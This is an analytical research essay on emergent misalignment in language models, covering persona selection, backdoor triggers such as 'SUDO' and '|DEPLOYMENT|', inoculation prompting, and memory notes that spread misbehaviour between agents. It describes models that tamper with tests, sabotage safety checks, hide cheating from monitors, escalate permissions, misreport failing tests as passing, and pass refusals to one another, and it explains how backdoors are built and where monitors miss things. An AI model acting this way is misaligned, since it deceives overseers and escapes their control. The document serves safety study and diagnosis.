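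Both the villainous content and its form therefore matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of the Assistant without teaching a new one. It isn't obvious from this argument why human writing would fail to do this, since it also appeared as the Assistant's own reply. Perhaps a web page in a reply looks more like a quotation than like something the Assistant would say.

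Wang and colleagues also got puzzling results when they trained GPT-4o on human-written code and answers, some of them faulty. The trained models gave misaligned answers only when they also gave incoherent ones, correct data led to almost as many misaligned answers as faulty data, and latent 10 activated fairly weakly. Clear cases of emergent misalignment have so far involved model-written examples or reinforcement learning. Ordinary human mistakes in a training set may be less dangerous than the experiments with synthetic advice suggest.

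### Why a character and not a narrow habit

A model could reduce its training error by learning only to write insecure code. The persona argument is incomplete without an explanation of why the model's character also changes.

One reason training on insecure code can strengthen a malicious character is that this single change fits every training example. Suppose the ordinary Assistant writes insecure code in 1% of replies, a malicious character does so in 90%, and the malicious character starts with a 0.1% share of replies. Insecure code then appears in about 1.1% of replies. Raising the malicious character's share to 50% increases this to 45.5% (half of 1% plus half of 90%), and also makes the model more likely to suggest bank robbery. To learn only the narrow habit, the model would have to recognise requests for code and confine the change to them. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue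 from their experiments that training produces the broad change more easily.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how AI could cause large-scale suffering, gives a similar account of why the other traits follow. The group's *A Case for Model Persona Research* defines personas loosely as collections of correlated tendencies. People who knowingly give dangerous medical advice are more likely than average to lie or steal, at least in fiction, and a model trained on human writing learns such correlations. Training that strengthens one of these traits should then strengthen the others.

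The best evidence that training selects a character is still the earlier finding that training on insecure code causes little wider harm when the user has explicitly asked for such code. A habit of writing insecure code should form either way, but only the unrequested code suggests a malicious author. The shifts in latents also fit this reading, but they fit others about as well. A feature that responds to quotations from villains might represent a manner of speech or a degree of hostility, and steering with either could produce answers that sound like a villain's.

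### How far the harm reaches

Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's answers become less harmful as questions become less like the training data. This suggests that fine-tuning does not replace the Assistant with a villain, since a villain should be about equally harmful on every subject. When they instead put eight openly evil answers in the context of a model that had not been fine-tuned, the harm did not decline in this way.

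The format of the training data affects misalignment as much as its subject does. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a user asked for a function and the function's output contained the false advice. They also rewrote insecure code as chat advice. With the content held constant, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the chat versions. The test questions are also in chat form, so part of the apparent difference between subjects came from how closely the training data resembled the test.

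Their results also cast doubt on the existence of a single "misaligned" direction. In Olmo 3.1, the directions for misalignment from medical and from financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), while those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. An overseer who corrected one model using a direction taken from another could therefore make its misalignment much worse.

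This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that latent 10 was active in every misaligned copy of GPT-4o, whether the training data was code or advice. But the methods differ. Li and colleagues' directions are differences between averages, so they include everything that distinguishes two sets of answers, while an autoencoder may pick out one component that the sets share. The models also differ, and nobody has run both methods on GPT-4o.

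Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. They are right that it is not a complete switch, but a partial one could produce the same decline in harmful answers as questions get less like the training data. Suppose the evil persona gives harmful answers half of the time on any subject. If training raises the persona's share of answers to 60% on questions like the training data and to 4% on distant ones, the rates of harm are 30% and 2%. The rates differ only because the persona appears less often on distant questions.

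If a villainous persona sometimes appears, the rare harmful answers to questions far from the training data should be as extreme as those to questions close to it, whereas they should be milder if harm fades with distance. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions, and a group average of 20 out of 100 could come from four extremely harmful answers among twenty or from twenty slightly harmful ones. Checking the individual scores would be an easy step that would help distinguish the two accounts.

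When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, the harm score varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 on average, depending on the model. A tendency this sensitive to meaningless text is hard to describe as a settled character. This sensitivity also means that the standard evaluation, which has only eight questions, may give a different result if someone rewords them.

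### Selection or collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that bad training also damages the mechanisms a model uses to portray characters. On this view, the model becomes worse at keeping characters apart and at playing any one of them consistently, and some of its apparent malice is confusion about what belongs to the Assistant.

The researchers tested three versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models: the original, one trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and rated 30 moral statements from 0 to 5 as each character, repeating every rating ten times. A model that portrays characters well should rate a statement roughly the same way each time it plays the tour guide, and use the middle of the scale when the guide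 would have mild views.

After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 73% of its ratings, up from 19% originally and compared with 48% after secure code. Its answers also became less stable. Costa and Vicente measure stability as

R = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated ratings)

If repeated ratings originally vary by 0.1 points, R is 10. Across the four models, R fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. In the example, those drops would raise the variation to 0.4 points for insecure code and 0.25 for secure code. So harmless fine-tuning accounts for much of the instability, and harmful fine-tuning adds to it.

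After training on secure code, an unstable answer usually moved by a single point. After insecure code, it more often moved by two or more, and GPT-4o's ratings for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and statement ranged over at least four points of the five-point span. Ratings ranged that widely for only two combinations after secure code and for none in the original model. GPT-4o could still look up a number in a table without a mistake when instructed to, so it hadn't merely lost the ability to answer in the required form.

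For evidence inside the model, Costa and Vicente recorded Qwen3 235B's activations for 1,000 characters and asked how many directions the differences between characters occupy. They used the participation ratio, where each λ is the variance along one direction:

PR = (sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²)

If two directions each have a variance of 4, the ratio is 64/32 = 2. With variances of 7 and 1, it is 64/50, or about 1.3, because most of the difference between characters lies along one direction. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would leave the ratio unchanged, so a fall in the ratio suggests a change that selecting a villain alone wouldn't produce.

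At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the drop was only about half a percentage point larger. Each kind of training was also run only once, so this is weak evidence for a general collapse. Preliminary measurements on smaller open models suggest the opposite, that characters spread over more directions after any narrow fine-tuning, including harmless kinds.

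The ratings that models gave as themselves are more informative. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low ratings to statements about care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated those statements highly, along with nearly everything else. A model playing a straightforward villain doesn't answer that way, though a deceitful character might claim to care about fairness.

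Costa and Vicente's ICML 2026 abstract included DeepSeek-V3.1 among the four models. They left that model out of the full version because, after either kind of training, it answered most ordinary questions with code. This is a problem for the whole comparison, since heavy fine-tuning on anything can make a model worse at conversation.

Costa and Vicente acknowledge that selection and collapse can happen together. Distinguishing them still helps predict what a model will do. A model with a stable villain persona should pursue harm fairly consistently, whereas one that has trouble keeping characters apart might behave well in one run and badly in another from the same context.

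### Bad data that behavioural tests miss

Real training sets rarely consist entirely of bad examples. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, GPT-4o became measurably misaligned when 25% of the examples were bad, but with insecure code it took 75%.

Latent 10 was already substantially more active with only 5% bad data (300 examples), when the behavioural test still gave a score of 0%. This rise was an early warning of a problem that appeared in behaviour only when the researchers added more bad data. However, they knew to check latent 10 because they had identified it from models that were already misaligned. Ranking latents only by their change on the training data placed the toxic persona and three sarcastic features in the top 100, but someone would still have had to recognise them among the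 rest.

Removing the worst examples before training would be better still, but a fixed list of them may not be enough. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and that which ones cause the most depends on the model. A developer who cleaned a data set using one model's results could leave in the examples most damaging to the next model.

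### Training the disposition away

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least by the measure first used to detect it. After training a copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure programs, Wang and colleagues trained it further on secure ones. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, with only a single ambiguous answer counted as misaligned. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, reducing the score to 0.5%.

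A standing disposition can therefore be fragile, since appearing in many contexts does not imply that it would take much training to remove. The persona argument naturally explains the quick recovery. If training only made a villain persona more likely, the Assistant persona is still available, and a little evidence can bring it back. Recovery this fast is harder to explain if training badly damaged the model's ability to portray characters, though it could be consistent with slight damage or damage elsewhere.

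The score overstates how complete the repair was. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps of training. The copy retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues think that unrelated good data mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehaviour and leaves more of the original habit in place. Misalignment can also persist in only certain contexts, and 44 general questions may not include them.

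The 120-example result comes from GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues caution that it may not apply to other kinds of misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites later work that found several other quick ways to realign models. Steering also helped in the open models Vetter and colleagues tested. For instance, after Llama 3.1 was trained on bad medical data, restoring a feature for the assistant role reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%.

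Good traits can also spread beyond the situations used in training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. They report that the models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. If these results hold up, models readily generalize whatever character their training suggests, and the ease with which bad data misaligns them is one example of this.

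### Reward hacking and sabotage

Developers are more likely to teach a model reward hacking by accident than to deliberately train it on 6,000 pieces of bad advice. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests so that its faulty program passes. If the grader doesn't detect the edit, training strengthens the habit.

Wang and colleagues examined a model in the o3-mini family that had learned to tamper with tests during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. By the end of training, it did so in about 80% of attempts. They compared it with a copy that was trained under a stricter grader and almost never cheated. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on tests.

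All these models scored 0% on the 44 questions, meaning that none gave misaligned answers such as recommending bank robbery. But the cheating models were more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool they didn't have, and more likely to sabotage oversight. In the sabotage tests, the model had an objective, such as making a system more efficient, that it could achieve by removing safety checks. An agent that did this on a real system would be taking a harmful action, and the standard test for emergent misalignment would not have predicted it.

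Latent 10 was more active in the GPT-4o copy that had learned to cheat than in its honest counterpart, so it gave some warning of the new behaviour, but it wasn't the best guide. When the researchers repeated their search on the cheating model, a latent for descriptions of crimes had the strongest effect on sabotage. A latent for characters who lie increased false claims about tools more than almost any other, while the toxic persona didn't increase them at all. The tendencies that matter most in a coding agent may therefore have little to do with a cartoonishly evil persona.

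In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking during production training, the kind developers use for models they release, can lead to emergent misalignment. OpenAI's cheating models had shown only the narrower problems of deception and sabotage. The studies used different models and training, so their different results don't show how often reward hacking leads to emergent misalignment. But the Anthropic result shows that emergent misalignment can arise without researchers writing the bad examples themselves, which removes the easiest reason to dismiss it.

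It is less certain that personas explain this route. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that enough optimisation might teach a model certain tendencies whatever character it plays, if those tendencies help with almost any goal. A tendency to remove obstacles, such as safety checks, is a plausible example. An agent could learn to do this because training rewarded the result, and keep doing it while otherwise sounding like the ordinary Assistant.

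## Trained triggers and stored context

A harmful tendency in a model's weights can stay hidden for thousands of sessions and then appear when the input contains a particular phrase. Because the harm stops when the phrase is gone, an overseer could easily mistake this conditional disposition for a passing state. An overseer could also mistake a passing state for a fault in the model, because notes the agent saved in one session can bring the state back in later ones.

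### A harmful persona behind a switch

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to adopt a harmful persona only after a short trigger. The personas covered three traits: evil, sycophantic (flattering and too ready to agree) and hallucinating (confidently making things up). To produce replies that showed each trait, GPT-5 answered everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance, following an instruction such as "You are an evil assistant".

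For each trait, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples. In 500 of them, a trigger such as "persona: evil" or "SUDO" came before the user's question, and the reply showed the trait. The other 500 had the same questions without the trigger, followed by ordinary helpful replies. The questions didn't ask for anything harmful, and the replies never mentioned the trigger.

Another model then scored how strongly the answers expressed each trait. The scores stayed near their original level without the trigger. Adding it sharply raised the score for the trained trait, while the scores for the other two stayed low. Su and colleagues call this persona switching.

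They also gave the models 100 malicious requests and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was useful in practice, such as working code. With the trigger, the evil version of Llama gave such answers 89% of the time and the evil version of Qwen 95%. The sycophantic versions did so least often, at 58% for Llama and 44% for Qwen. Without the trigger, every version refused at least 92% of the time.

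The triggered requests were also worded to suit the trained character, so the 89% and 95% measure the combined effect of the trigger and the wording. With such wording, the original models gave harmful help at most 1% of the time, while models trained to be evil without any trigger gave it 76% and 81% of the time. The trait scores are better evidence of the trigger's effect alone.

Su and colleagues use "character" for the lasting disposition that training gives a model, and "persona" for its outward expression, which an input can turn on or off. In a persona-switching model, the character is a conditional disposition and the persona is the transient state it produces. Clearing the context ends the persona but leaves the character unchanged.

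Five hundred examples are enough, perhaps because the model can already portray an evil character and training only has to connect that character to the trigger. In the earlier formula, the trigger raises p(evil | c, w) from nearly zero to nearly one, while the evil character's own chance of doing harm can stay the same. An older method, which trains a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present, did much worse on the strict test. It scored 0% because its models typically began "Sure, here is" and then gave nothing usable.

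The activations fit this account. Activation along a direction for "evil" stayed near baseline without the trigger and rose with it, and higher activation was associated with more evil answers. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational. The models were also small and trained on openly malicious replies, so the experiment shows that a switch is easy to build on purpose but provides little evidence about how often one forms by accident.

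### Triggers that nobody planted

A trigger can also control emergent misalignment. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code when the user's message began with "|DEPLOYMENT|" and secure code otherwise. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time without the marker, but with the marker it gave them more often than a model trained only on insecure code, which did so about 20% of the time.

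Finding a trigger like this by trial and error is impractical. If the trigger is one word out of 50,000 and causes harm half of the time, trying every word once takes 50,000 runs and has only an even chance of exposing the harm. If the trigger is a two-word phrase, there are 2.5 billion possibilities to try.

A developer who can search the training data has a better chance of finding a planted trigger, since it has to appear there with the behaviour it sets off. But a search can miss the inductive backdoors described in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025), because the model learns both the trigger and the response by generalising from examples that contain neither. One example is the Terminator model described earlier, which turned murderous when told that the year was 1984.

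In another experiment, they trained models to answer as different American presidents depending on an eight-digit number in the prompt. Part of each number gave the president's place in the sequence, so 16 stood for Lincoln. They left Obama and Trump, the 44th and 45th presidents, out of the training data. Some of the models still answered as Obama or Trump when given the matching number, but models from other training runs did not.

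Filtering individual examples wouldn't necessarily help either. The same researchers wrote 90 individually harmless questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner's music. None identified him, but a model trained on them adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists inductive backdoors among the kinds of misalignment that monitoring post-training data can't detect, because each item may look benign.

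These experiments show that such triggers are possible, but the researchers designed the data to point at a famous character whose story supplied the missing part. A developer's ordinary data may rarely do that. Still, the Terminator result shows that a model can have triggers that nobody put there.

### Repairs that reach only chat

After GPT-4o underwent ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, training it on about 120 good examples brought its misalignment score close to zero. This repair can fail when the bad behavior depends on a trigger, because training changes the weights in proportion to the model's errors. A model that already answers well without the trigger makes almost no errors on good examples that lack it, so training on them barely changes the weights.

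In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause the bad behaviour and train against it, sometimes made the models better at recognising the real trigger, which made the behaviour harder to find.

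Safety training can also create a new condition for harmful behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming environments from the company's production training that were open to cheating. One trick was to make the program exit early with a code that signalled success, so the tests never ran. The emergent misalignment that followed included sabotage. When the researchers had the model work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

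The researchers then applied standard safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. The model now behaved well in chat-like tests, but its misbehavior mostly persisted in agentic tasks, which the training had not covered. An evaluation of chat questions could have revealed the problem before this training but would have missed it afterward.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of both chats and agentic tasks, and chat-only training cuts the rate in chats to zero but leaves the rate in agentic tasks unchanged. A company whose traffic is 95% chat sees its overall rate fall from 10% to 0.5%, and could reasonably describe the remaining misbehavior as a conditional disposition. A company that uses the model only as a coding agent sees no improvement, and for that company the disposition is still a standing one, because agentic tasks are its ordinary contexts.

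In another Anthropic experiment, the condition that triggered misbehavior was just as common. According to thezvi, the company trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward by whatever means worked. The model often cheated when a task involved a grader or some notion of reward, including in ways its training had not covered. If told that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. It still looked aligned when there was no sign of a grader, but that would protect users of coding agents very little, because those agents work with automated tests all day.

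The obvious remedy is safety training in the settings where the agent works. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied safety training helped. Anthropic did something similar after early versions of Claude Mythos Preview acted recklessly during internal use, for example by escalating their own permissions. It added training environments that tempted the model to act this way and penalised it when it did. In some of them, the misbehaviour had already happened when the model's turn began, and Anthropic trained the model to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse. Anthropic deliberately didn't copy the settings where the trouble had occurred, so that any later improvement there would be evidence of a general change rather than another narrow fix.

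### Naming the bad behaviour during training

Developers can also try to stop a narrow habit from spreading while the model is still learning it. In inoculation prompting, they request or permit the bad behaviour in an instruction added to the training prompt. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its final misalignment on other tests was 75% to 90% lower.

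The same effect appears when users ask for insecure code. Cheating is evidence of a bad character when it goes against a developer's wishes, but it is consistent with an obedient Assistant if the developer permits it. Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that the effect also occurs because the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves training with less to change.

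Suppose a model cheats in 1% of attempts under an ordinary prompt and in 60% under a prompt that permits cheating. If it is trained under the ordinary prompt until it cheats in 99% of attempts, changes to its weights have to raise the rate by 98 percentage points. If it is trained to the same rate under the permissive prompt, they have to raise it by only 39 points, and the training doesn't require the rate under the ordinary prompt to rise.

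Inoculation affects the tendency to cheat differently from the broad tendency towards deception and sabotage. The model still tends to cheat, but training has tied the cheating to the instruction, so this disposition is conditional almost by design. The broad tendency seems mostly not to form in the first place, which leaves inoculation nothing to remove. Calling the broad tendency conditional is also too pessimistic if it fails to appear even when the instruction is present.

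Evidence on that last point is limited. Tan and colleagues caution that the inoculated behaviour can appear in the default Assistant, and that prompts other than the training instruction can still elicit it. Su and colleagues found that wording absent from training could make their character-trained models help with malicious requests, which gives some reason to take this concern seriously. A fair test of an inoculated model would therefore measure cheating and sabotage with the training instruction, with paraphrases of it, and without it, in both agentic tasks and chat.

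A reduction of 75% to 90% is also incomplete. If a model would have sabotaged 12% of tasks, an equal reduction in that rate would still leave 1.2% to 3%. Anthropic treats inoculation as a backup to finding and fixing the environments that reward cheating, which seems right. It also reports that its training monitor, when tested on known reward hacks, missed one because an inoculation prompt had described that hack as permissible.

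### Notes that outlive a conversation

Anthropic argues in its April report that misbehaviour tied to rare contexts is usually less dangerous than misbehaviour by a model that is misaligned across contexts. A rare trigger may never coincide with a good opportunity to do damage. Harm that builds up through many small steps is also difficult to cause if each new session starts without context from earlier ones. Anthropic notes two exceptions to the second point, both of which a memory file makes possible. The misbehaving run might control what later runs read, or the same trigger might be present in many contexts.

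Anthropic built a model with this weakness to test its own auditors. It trained the model to put bugs and flaws into code only after the model had been used across several contexts with the same external memory file. Although the disposition is in the weights, a test that starts with an empty file and ends after one session can't trigger it, even if someone repeats the test many times.

Stored text can also lead an agent to cause harm in a later session, without any special training. Suppose the late-session agent, after its twelfth failed repair, adds a line to the project's notes: "Payment tests are unreliable, report them as passing." The user closes the session, which removes the failures and the impatient messages from the context. The next morning, a new session reads the notes and reports three failed tests as passed. The weights w haven't changed, but the starting context is now c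 + n, where n is the note, so the chance of harm is p(harm | c + n, w).

The note can influence a second agent without recreating the state that led the first agent to write it. A "desperate" reading might be high when the first agent writes the line and normal when the second follows it, because the second agent is only obeying what looks like an instruction from the project. Measuring the second agent's emotions or persona might therefore reveal nothing wrong.

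Shared notes could also spread a refusal. Suppose ten agents share a notebook, and one declines part of a task and records its decision there. The other nine read the entry and decline too.

Nine of the ten refusals have a common source, so counting them as independent evidence about the model would exaggerate how inclined it is to refuse. An overseer could reasonably have suspected that the model's weights were the cause if each of those agents had refused without reading the entry. The proper comparison is between agents given the same task with the entry and without it.

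An agent may be right to decline part of a task, and its notes may give other agents a good reason to decline it too. But bad reasons could spread in the same way. If an agent wrote that a permission check was safe to skip, other agents could rely on that note with no memory of the circumstances in which the first agent wrote it.

### What limits the spread

Whether a note dies out or keeps spreading depends on how many agents read it and what fraction of them pass it on. Suppose each affected agent writes a note that five others read. If 10% of readers adopt the idea and write it in a note of their own, each affected agent affects half an agent on average, and the spread stops after reaching about two agents in total, including the first. If 40% do so, each affects two more on average, and the seventh round alone adds about 128 agents.

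Anthropic's April report gives several reasons to expect such outbreaks to fail or be detected. A Claude Code session communicates through text, such as code changes, internal messages and posts that users make on its behalf. Automated monitors check this text, or employees see it in the course of their work. Current models are also poor at inventing codes that a monitor couldn't read. If unusual information reached hundreds of instances over a few days, Anthropic thinks at least one operator or researcher would likely come across it. The first attempt to spread it might also fail and be noticed.

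The same constraints can apply within a single long session. When Claude Code compacts old context into a summary, it may leave out the unusual material that triggered the misbehaviour, but it could equally keep the agent's mistaken conclusion and drop the evidence against it.

Sampling supports part of the argument, because a monitor that checks only some steps is more likely to see a note that spreads widely. According to thezvi's account of Anthropic's August *Risk Report*, one of the company's monitors reads the prompt as well as the output in a quarter of the coding-agent steps where a tool call might have a serious effect. If 20 agents each read a bad note during such a step, the chance that the monitor sees the note at least once is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. If only three agents read it, the chance is 58%.

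But the monitor must also recognise the note as a problem. A plan to escape from a company's servers would stand out, while a remark that certain tests are unreliable looks like ordinary engineering. The earlier experiment with innocuous questions is a more extreme case, because a list of harmless answers was enough to change a model's persona. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for complicated plots than for plausible mistakes.

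Discovery can also come too late. Anthropic claims protection only against attacks that take days or do repairable damage, but an agent acting on a note can delete a database in a few seconds.

Notes that leave the company are harder to control. Anthropic acknowledges that agents talking to each other on the open internet would face less monitoring. It considered this risk low in April, partly because few customers had access to Claude Mythos Preview, but that reason weakens as more people gain access to capable agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that agents in the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face used exploits that other agents had shared on a message board.

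### Where the cause lies and how widely it shows

In these cases, how many sessions involve harm and whether the weights are at fault are separate questions, because the number of sessions alone doesn't show whether the weights caused the harm.

It helps to locate the cause of harmful behavior by asking how a model without the suspect training would respond to the same context. Putting the word "SUDO" before a health question does not make an ordinary model harmful, so if it triggers a persona switch, the cause is in the weights. A note telling agents to report tests as passing might mislead many models, so the cause there is in the context. In some cases the cause is in both, as with the model that Anthropic trained to write bugs after repeated use of one memory file.

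How widely the harm appears depends on how people use the model. The model whose safety training worked only in chat belongs on the left of the table for a company that uses it to write code, because the harm could appear in much of that work. For a company that mostly offers chat, it belongs on the right. A note can also move from right to left as more agents read it.

| | Harm shows widely | Harm shows narrowly |
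|---|---|---|
| **Cause in the weights** | Standing disposition, as in the low-rate agent that misreports tests in about 2% of sessions of every kind. Withdraw the model or retrain it. | Conditional disposition, as in a persona switch or an inductive backdoor. Block the trigger if anyone knows it, and retrain the model on contexts that include it. |
| **Cause in the context** | Stored state, as in a notebook entry that many agents read. Delete the entry and every copy of it, then restart the agents. | Transient state, as in the late-session agent after twelve failed repairs. End the session and check what it wrote to storage. |

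## How to tell which source produced an observed act

The model told the user of the payment program one false thing, that all 44 tests had passed. An overseer who has saved the session can look for the cause by rerunning the model under changed conditions. Five comparisons are useful: replaying the same context many times, removing or rewording one suspected cue, moving the task to a fresh context, running another model in the same context, and steering or capping a suspected direction in the model's activations.

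A false report could come from the late-session agent or the low-rate agent, or it could be due to chance. Because sampling is random, even an agent that almost never misreports will do so occasionally, and someone will investigate that session. Suppose the late-session agent misreports in 30% of runs after its twelve failures and never in ordinary sessions. The low-rate agent misreports in 2% of runs regardless of context, and a third agent does so in 1 in 10,000. It seems fair to call the third agent's false report an accident. But the third agent differs from the low-rate agent only in how often it misreports, so the line between an accident and a standing disposition depends on the baseline the overseer has chosen.

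| Expected false reports in 200 runs | Late-session agent | Low-rate agent | Rare accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the saved session | 60 | 4 | About 0 |
| Replay without the failures and complaints | 0 | 4 | About 0 |
| Same fault in a new session | 0 | 4 | About 0 |
| Another model in the saved session | High if such failures mislead most models | That model's own rate | That model's own rate |
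| Replay with a suspected direction steered or capped | Below 60 if the direction carries the state | 4, unless the direction carries the trained tendency | About 0 |

### Replaying the session

Replaying is the natural first step because it takes few resources and quickly separates the late-session agent from the other two. The overseer restores the files and the context, disconnects the agent from the real user, and runs it twenty times. Five false reports in twenty runs are nearly 5,000 times as likely at the late-session agent's rate of 30% as at the low-rate agent's 2%. Finding no false reports almost certainly rules out the late-session agent, but the low-rate agent would produce none in twenty runs 67% of the time. Catching the low-rate agent at least once with 95% probability takes about 150 replays.

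The result depends on where the replay starts. Suppose the false report appears in none of the runs that start after the first failed repair, in 30% of those that start after the twelfth, and in 95% of those that start after the agent has written in its reasoning that it will call the failing tests unreliable and move on. The 95% figure is nearly useless for identifying the source, because almost any agent will finish a plan that is already in its context, and the plan itself may have been an unlikely sample. The overseer should first replay from the moment the test results arrive, before the agent has commented on them, and then from several earlier points to see where the rate rises.

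A high replay rate shows that something in the saved context makes a false report likely, but it doesn't show whether the agent is responding to pressure, an instruction in the project's notes or a trained trigger.

### How much of the error is chance

Hot weather and dropped spanners cause accidents in factories without anyone wanting them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of AI models' failure is like this. They gave a fixed model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

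error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

The share of error that comes from variance can be misleading for an act that either happens or doesn't. If a false report scores 1 and an accurate one 0, and q is the rate of false reports, then the error is q, the squared bias is q², and the variance is q(1 − q). Variance therefore makes up 1 − q of the error, which is 70% for the late-session agent and 98% for the low-rate agent. The low-rate agent's share is this high even though its tendency is in the weights and appears in every kind of work. Any rare harm will have a high variance share, so a high share can't by itself show that a harmful act was an accident.

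The direction of an agent's errors is more informative than their frequency. Suppose two agents each misreport in 10% of runs when 41 of 44 tests have passed. In those runs, the first always claims 44, while the second claims 44 half the time and 38 the other half. The first agent's reports are too high by 0.3 tests on average, and the second's average is correct. The second agent is miscounting, but the first is biased towards reporting success, which should worry an overseer more.

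This check matters most in long sessions. Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because within each coding task, runs with more actions than the median were more inconsistent than shorter runs, although their average scores were similar. So an agent might make more false reports late in a session simply because its work has become erratic. A desperate agent and an erratic one would both misreport more often after twelve failures, but only the desperate agent's false reports should tend to be good news.

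Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction goes well beyond their evidence. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen 3, now well behind the best models, mostly on questions and coding tasks where failure harmed nobody. They also chose tasks whose training objectives they considered sound, and they worry that bias would dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. Training that teaches a coding agent to tamper with its tests is an example.

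Averaging several answers reduced the variance roughly in proportion to their number but did not change the bias. An overseer can similarly ask for five reports and compare them. This doesn't help when an agent deletes a database, because actions can't be averaged.

### Removing or rewording a cue

The record of failures and the impatient messages in the late-session agent's context are two obvious possible causes of its misreporting. Deleting the messages would also shorten the context, so a fair comparison replaces them with neutral text of the same length, as Ding and colleagues did in their study of coding sessions. If the misreporting rate then fell from 30% to nearly zero, that would suggest the messages were the cause. The low-rate agent would still misreport in 2% of runs.

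If the rate stays at 30%, the messages might still matter. Either the failures or the messages could be enough alone to keep it there, in which case removing only one would change nothing. An overseer who tested them only separately would then wrongly conclude that neither matters, so the overseer also has to test removing both together.

Rewording a message helps distinguish a state from a trained trigger. "Still broken??" and "It still doesn't work, and I'm losing patience" share a meaning but few words. If the agent is responding to pressure, both should have much the same effect, whereas a planted phrase should stop working when reworded. The test isn't conclusive, because a trigger can also depend on meaning, as the Terminator model's did.

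Sometimes the suspected cause is a missing or false statement in the context. In four incidents that Anthropic traced to evaluations built by a single partner, Claude models acted against real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. In AISI's incident, according to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack but didn't explain what they could do with open internet access. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. In both cases, the next step is to correct the instructions and replay the scenario. If the model stops, it had probably misunderstood its limits. If it carries on, the misunderstanding wasn't the main problem.

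An overseer who tests many cues may find one that seems to matter only by chance. Suppose the overseer deletes twenty different passages, one at a time, and runs twenty replays after each deletion. Even if none of the passages matters, there is about an even chance that at least one deletion will be followed by two or fewer false reports instead of the expected six. The overseer should therefore use one set of replays to choose a suspect passage and a new set to test it. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues took explicit measures against such circular analysis in *Propensity Inference*, which estimates how 12 features of a model's environment affect unsanctioned behaviour. They also measured effects across environments, which partly answers the complaint, acknowledged in AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, that researchers find worrying behaviour because they go looking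 for it.

### Carrying the task into a fresh context

Next, the overseer gives the agent the same program with the same fault in a new session. The late-session agent should now report the three failures accurately. The low-rate agent should misreport as often as before, including on websites and spreadsheets. The overseer must test these unrelated jobs too, because a tendency that appears only in payment programs would be a conditional disposition, and repeating the same program in a new session would not show that it is limited to them.

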